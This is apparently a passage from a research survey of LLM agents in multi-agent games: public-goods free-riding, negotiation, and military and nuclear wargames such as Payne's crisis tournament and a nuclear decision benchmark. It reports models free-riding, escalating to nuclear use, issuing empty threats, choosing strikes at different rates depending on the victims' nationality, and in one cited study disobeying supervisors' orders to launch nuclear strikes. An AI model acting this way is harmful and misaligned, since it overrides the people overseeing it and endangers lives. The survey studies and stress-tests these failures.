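| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five are reasoning models. Each model played five games, except o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, which played one each because of the cost. Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, and its medium setting never free-rode, so the link between reasoning and free-riding is less simple than the paper's title suggests. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that some reasoning models of early 2025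 free-rode heavily.

The models' explanations help show why. Agents whose contributions declined appealed to the Nash equilibrium more often than cooperative agents did, by 32 percentage points, and they were right about the theory. Better foresight might have saved many of GovSim's lakes, but in this game it can lead an agent to free-ride.

Ranking these models by average payoff would have put some of them in the wrong order. The o1-preview agents free-rode in half of their choices and earned 43.5 tokens, while the GPT-4o-mini agents never free-rode and earned only 41.4. Punishment probably explains this, because it destroys 4 tokens each time an agent spends 1, whereas rewards only move tokens from one agent to another.

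The most striking case is the single game with high-effort o3-mini, where agents contributed an average of 12.6 tokens and should have earned about 47.5 a round, but earned 37. Punishment probably caused most of the shortfall. An agent could have kept 40 tokens by joining the group without sanctions and contributing nothing, so the average payoff was below the security level. The game was designed to study free-riding but produced some destructive conflict, which is not visible from the free-riding figures alone. One game is very little evidence, but researchers could easily check for the same pattern elsewhere by reporting how many tokens agents destroy.

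### Negotiations and early wargames

Most negotiation tests give agents nothing to destroy. Their averages can also be hard to interpret. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 63.7% of the best joint result, which could mean that about a third of the talks collapsed or that every deal fell about a third short. The threat scenarios of Oesterheld and colleagues ended once the model had given in or refused, so nobody had to carry out a failed threat.

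Wargames allow much more destruction. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old. In every simulation, eight agents based on the same model each led a different nation, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

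*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that the agents chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers in most of the models, so an average would have understated this danger. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including o1 and o3-mini, in which some models disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched nuclear strikes. Stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

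*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reuses the design of these games with a small model, Mistral-7B, over 14 simulated days. It reports that users with no technical background can control how much the model escalates by changing the prompt or the temperature, which sets how random the output is.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

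Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces an intended action and then chooses its actual one. Both sides choose at the same time. The 30 options run from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gives each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models receive only written descriptions. The side that chooses the more aggressive option usually gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game.

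| Level reached | Games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100%, and by both sides in 95% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike (850 or more) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | Reached three times | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages for each model are shares of the 14 sides it played, counting both sides when it faced itself.

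Gemini deliberately chose one of the three all-out attacks. The other two happened when a rule that simulates accidents escalated GPT-5.2's choices, which were a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Whenever a player chooses a nuclear option, the game has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps higher, and it doesn't tell the opponent that this was an accident.

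No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to follow through, so its opponents began to ignore them.

### Does the 95% refer to threats or to use?

News reports disagree about what Payne's most quoted figure, 95%, measures because the paper uses it for two outcomes. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games (20 of 21), and 95% of games also reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signalling in its headline and for tactical use in a quotation from Payne.

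The figure for nuclear use may be too high because it counts every game in which a player reached 450 or more. The options at 850 and 950 are threats to attack cities, which a player can make before anyone has fired a nuclear weapon. These threats have their full effect on territory only after someone has used a nuclear weapon, and Payne reports three that lacked the full effect. If those three threats came in separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, nuclear use occurred in 17 games, or 81%. The count also includes accidental escalation. Even so, the models used nuclear weapons in most of the games.

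The 95% is a share of games, so it doesn't mean that the models usually chose nuclear strikes. According to a critical LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or higher in at most 11% of its actions. Two players make 22 choices in an 11-turn game, so if each choice had an independent 11% chance of being a nuclear strike, the game would have a 92% chance of including at least one strike.

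### What the averages would have hidden

Win rates would not have measured the destruction. Every game had a winner and a loser, so the average win rate would be 50% whether or not the players launched nuclear strikes. An evaluator who chose a model by its win rate would have picked Claude, which had the best record, with eight wins in its 12 games against other models, and also reached the tactical level most often.

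The average level of escalation is only a little more useful. In games with a deadline, the three models averaged between 180 and 200, close to the value for moving nuclear weapons forward without using them. Gemini had the lowest average, but it deliberately started an all-out war in one of these games.

An average across scenarios would also have hidden GPT-5.2's change of behaviour. It reached the tactical level in one of the six sides it played without a deadline and in all eight it played with a deadline, which is 64% overall. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

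Testing GPT-5.2 only against itself would also have been misleading. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of it played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, its game against Claude escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland, and Claude's game against Gemini escalated to threats against cities.

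### Did the game cause the escalation?

Payne's critics doubt that the models' own tendencies explain these results. The LessWrong post objects that the game rewarded aggression and that accidents, which happened 46 times in 21 games, could only make an action more aggressive. The prompts also encouraged aggression. In one scenario, both players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, the prompt mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons but said that all options must be considered.

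The scoring is a further problem for studying mutual destruction. Territory is zero-sum, so a player can devastate the other country, suffer nuclear strikes itself and still win. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides launch all-out attacks in the same turn. The story given to the models resembles Chicken, but apart from that one outcome, the score does not penalize both players when neither backs down, so a player that cared only about winning would have had good reason to escalate.

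Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned to escalate from their training texts. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between language models show how the models behave but very little about how human leaders would, a limitation that matters less here because the models are the subject.

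In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), models playing two nuclear powers with a border dispute set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The models avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves made the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

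Payne anticipates part of this criticism. He argues that some historical framing is useful because the models can draw on what they know, and that each model played both sides. His best reply is that the three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios, so the framing alone can't have determined their choices. This shows that behavior depends partly on the model, but not how much any of them would escalate under other rules. League and Dawson's results, though thin, suggest that it could be much less. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about every finding.

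The effect of an explicit goal raises worries about conflict between AI systems whichever side is right, because developers and users routinely give agents goals. An agent that negotiates for a company, for example, will usually have instructions to get the best terms it can.

### Newer models and single decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both newer than the versions in Payne's games. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

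Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of these answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2% of answers for every model, and Claude never chose it. These rates are much lower than Payne's, but Jensen and colleagues count single answers, with no opponent to respond and no losing position to escape from. If a player had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use in each turn, it would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games.

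Gemini chose no escalation in 58% of answers and nuclear use in 1.9%, both the highest rates of any model. An average level of escalation would be misleading because the many peaceful answers would largely cancel out the few catastrophic ones.

When the escalation prompts were each repeated five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of them. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy between countries.

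A fixed list of answers can also make cooperation appear to break down. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. If the only options are "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", a model that would cooperate on certain conditions may be recorded as not cooperating.

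*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language a model reasons in affects its restraint. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommend a strike much less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

In an informal test from November 2026, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked still newer models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 trials when the other side's civilians were American, but struck in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Its average strike rate across the seven nationalities that Fitoussi lists was 52%, which hides these differences. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5, so even models with the same version number can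 differ.

### Common breakdowns and rare ones

Payne designed his crises to put the models under pressure, and 20 of 21 games went nuclear. The greater worry about deployed agents is that they might reach agreement thousands of times and then fail disastrously once. The tournament can't show how often that would happen, because nobody knows how often real agents would face such a crisis.

Small samples are also weak evidence of safety. Claude never chose all-out war in 14 attempts, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 19% in these scenarios. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has far more answers, but they all come from 151 scenarios that two people wrote. Repeating the same questions more times would not reveal a failure that occurs only in other situations.

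The models also faced no real consequences. They might be more careful in a real crisis, or they might treat it as another exercise. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, and that he is concerned about the advice such systems already give human strategists. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he adds that deception and risk-taking under pressure matter in any high-stakes use of AI. The results are more relevant to those uses than to the odds of a nuclear war, though a model's advice can do harm only if someone follows it.

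*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) argues that wargames can serve as stress tests to expose failures in agents that influence decisions, but that passing one does not show that an agent is safe enough for a real crisis. Payne's games were useful as stress tests because they showed that GPT-5.2's restraint could disappear when the scenario changed. A developer could repeat them with milder prompts, neutral accidents and a heavy penalty for both sides after any nuclear exchange, to see which failures remain.
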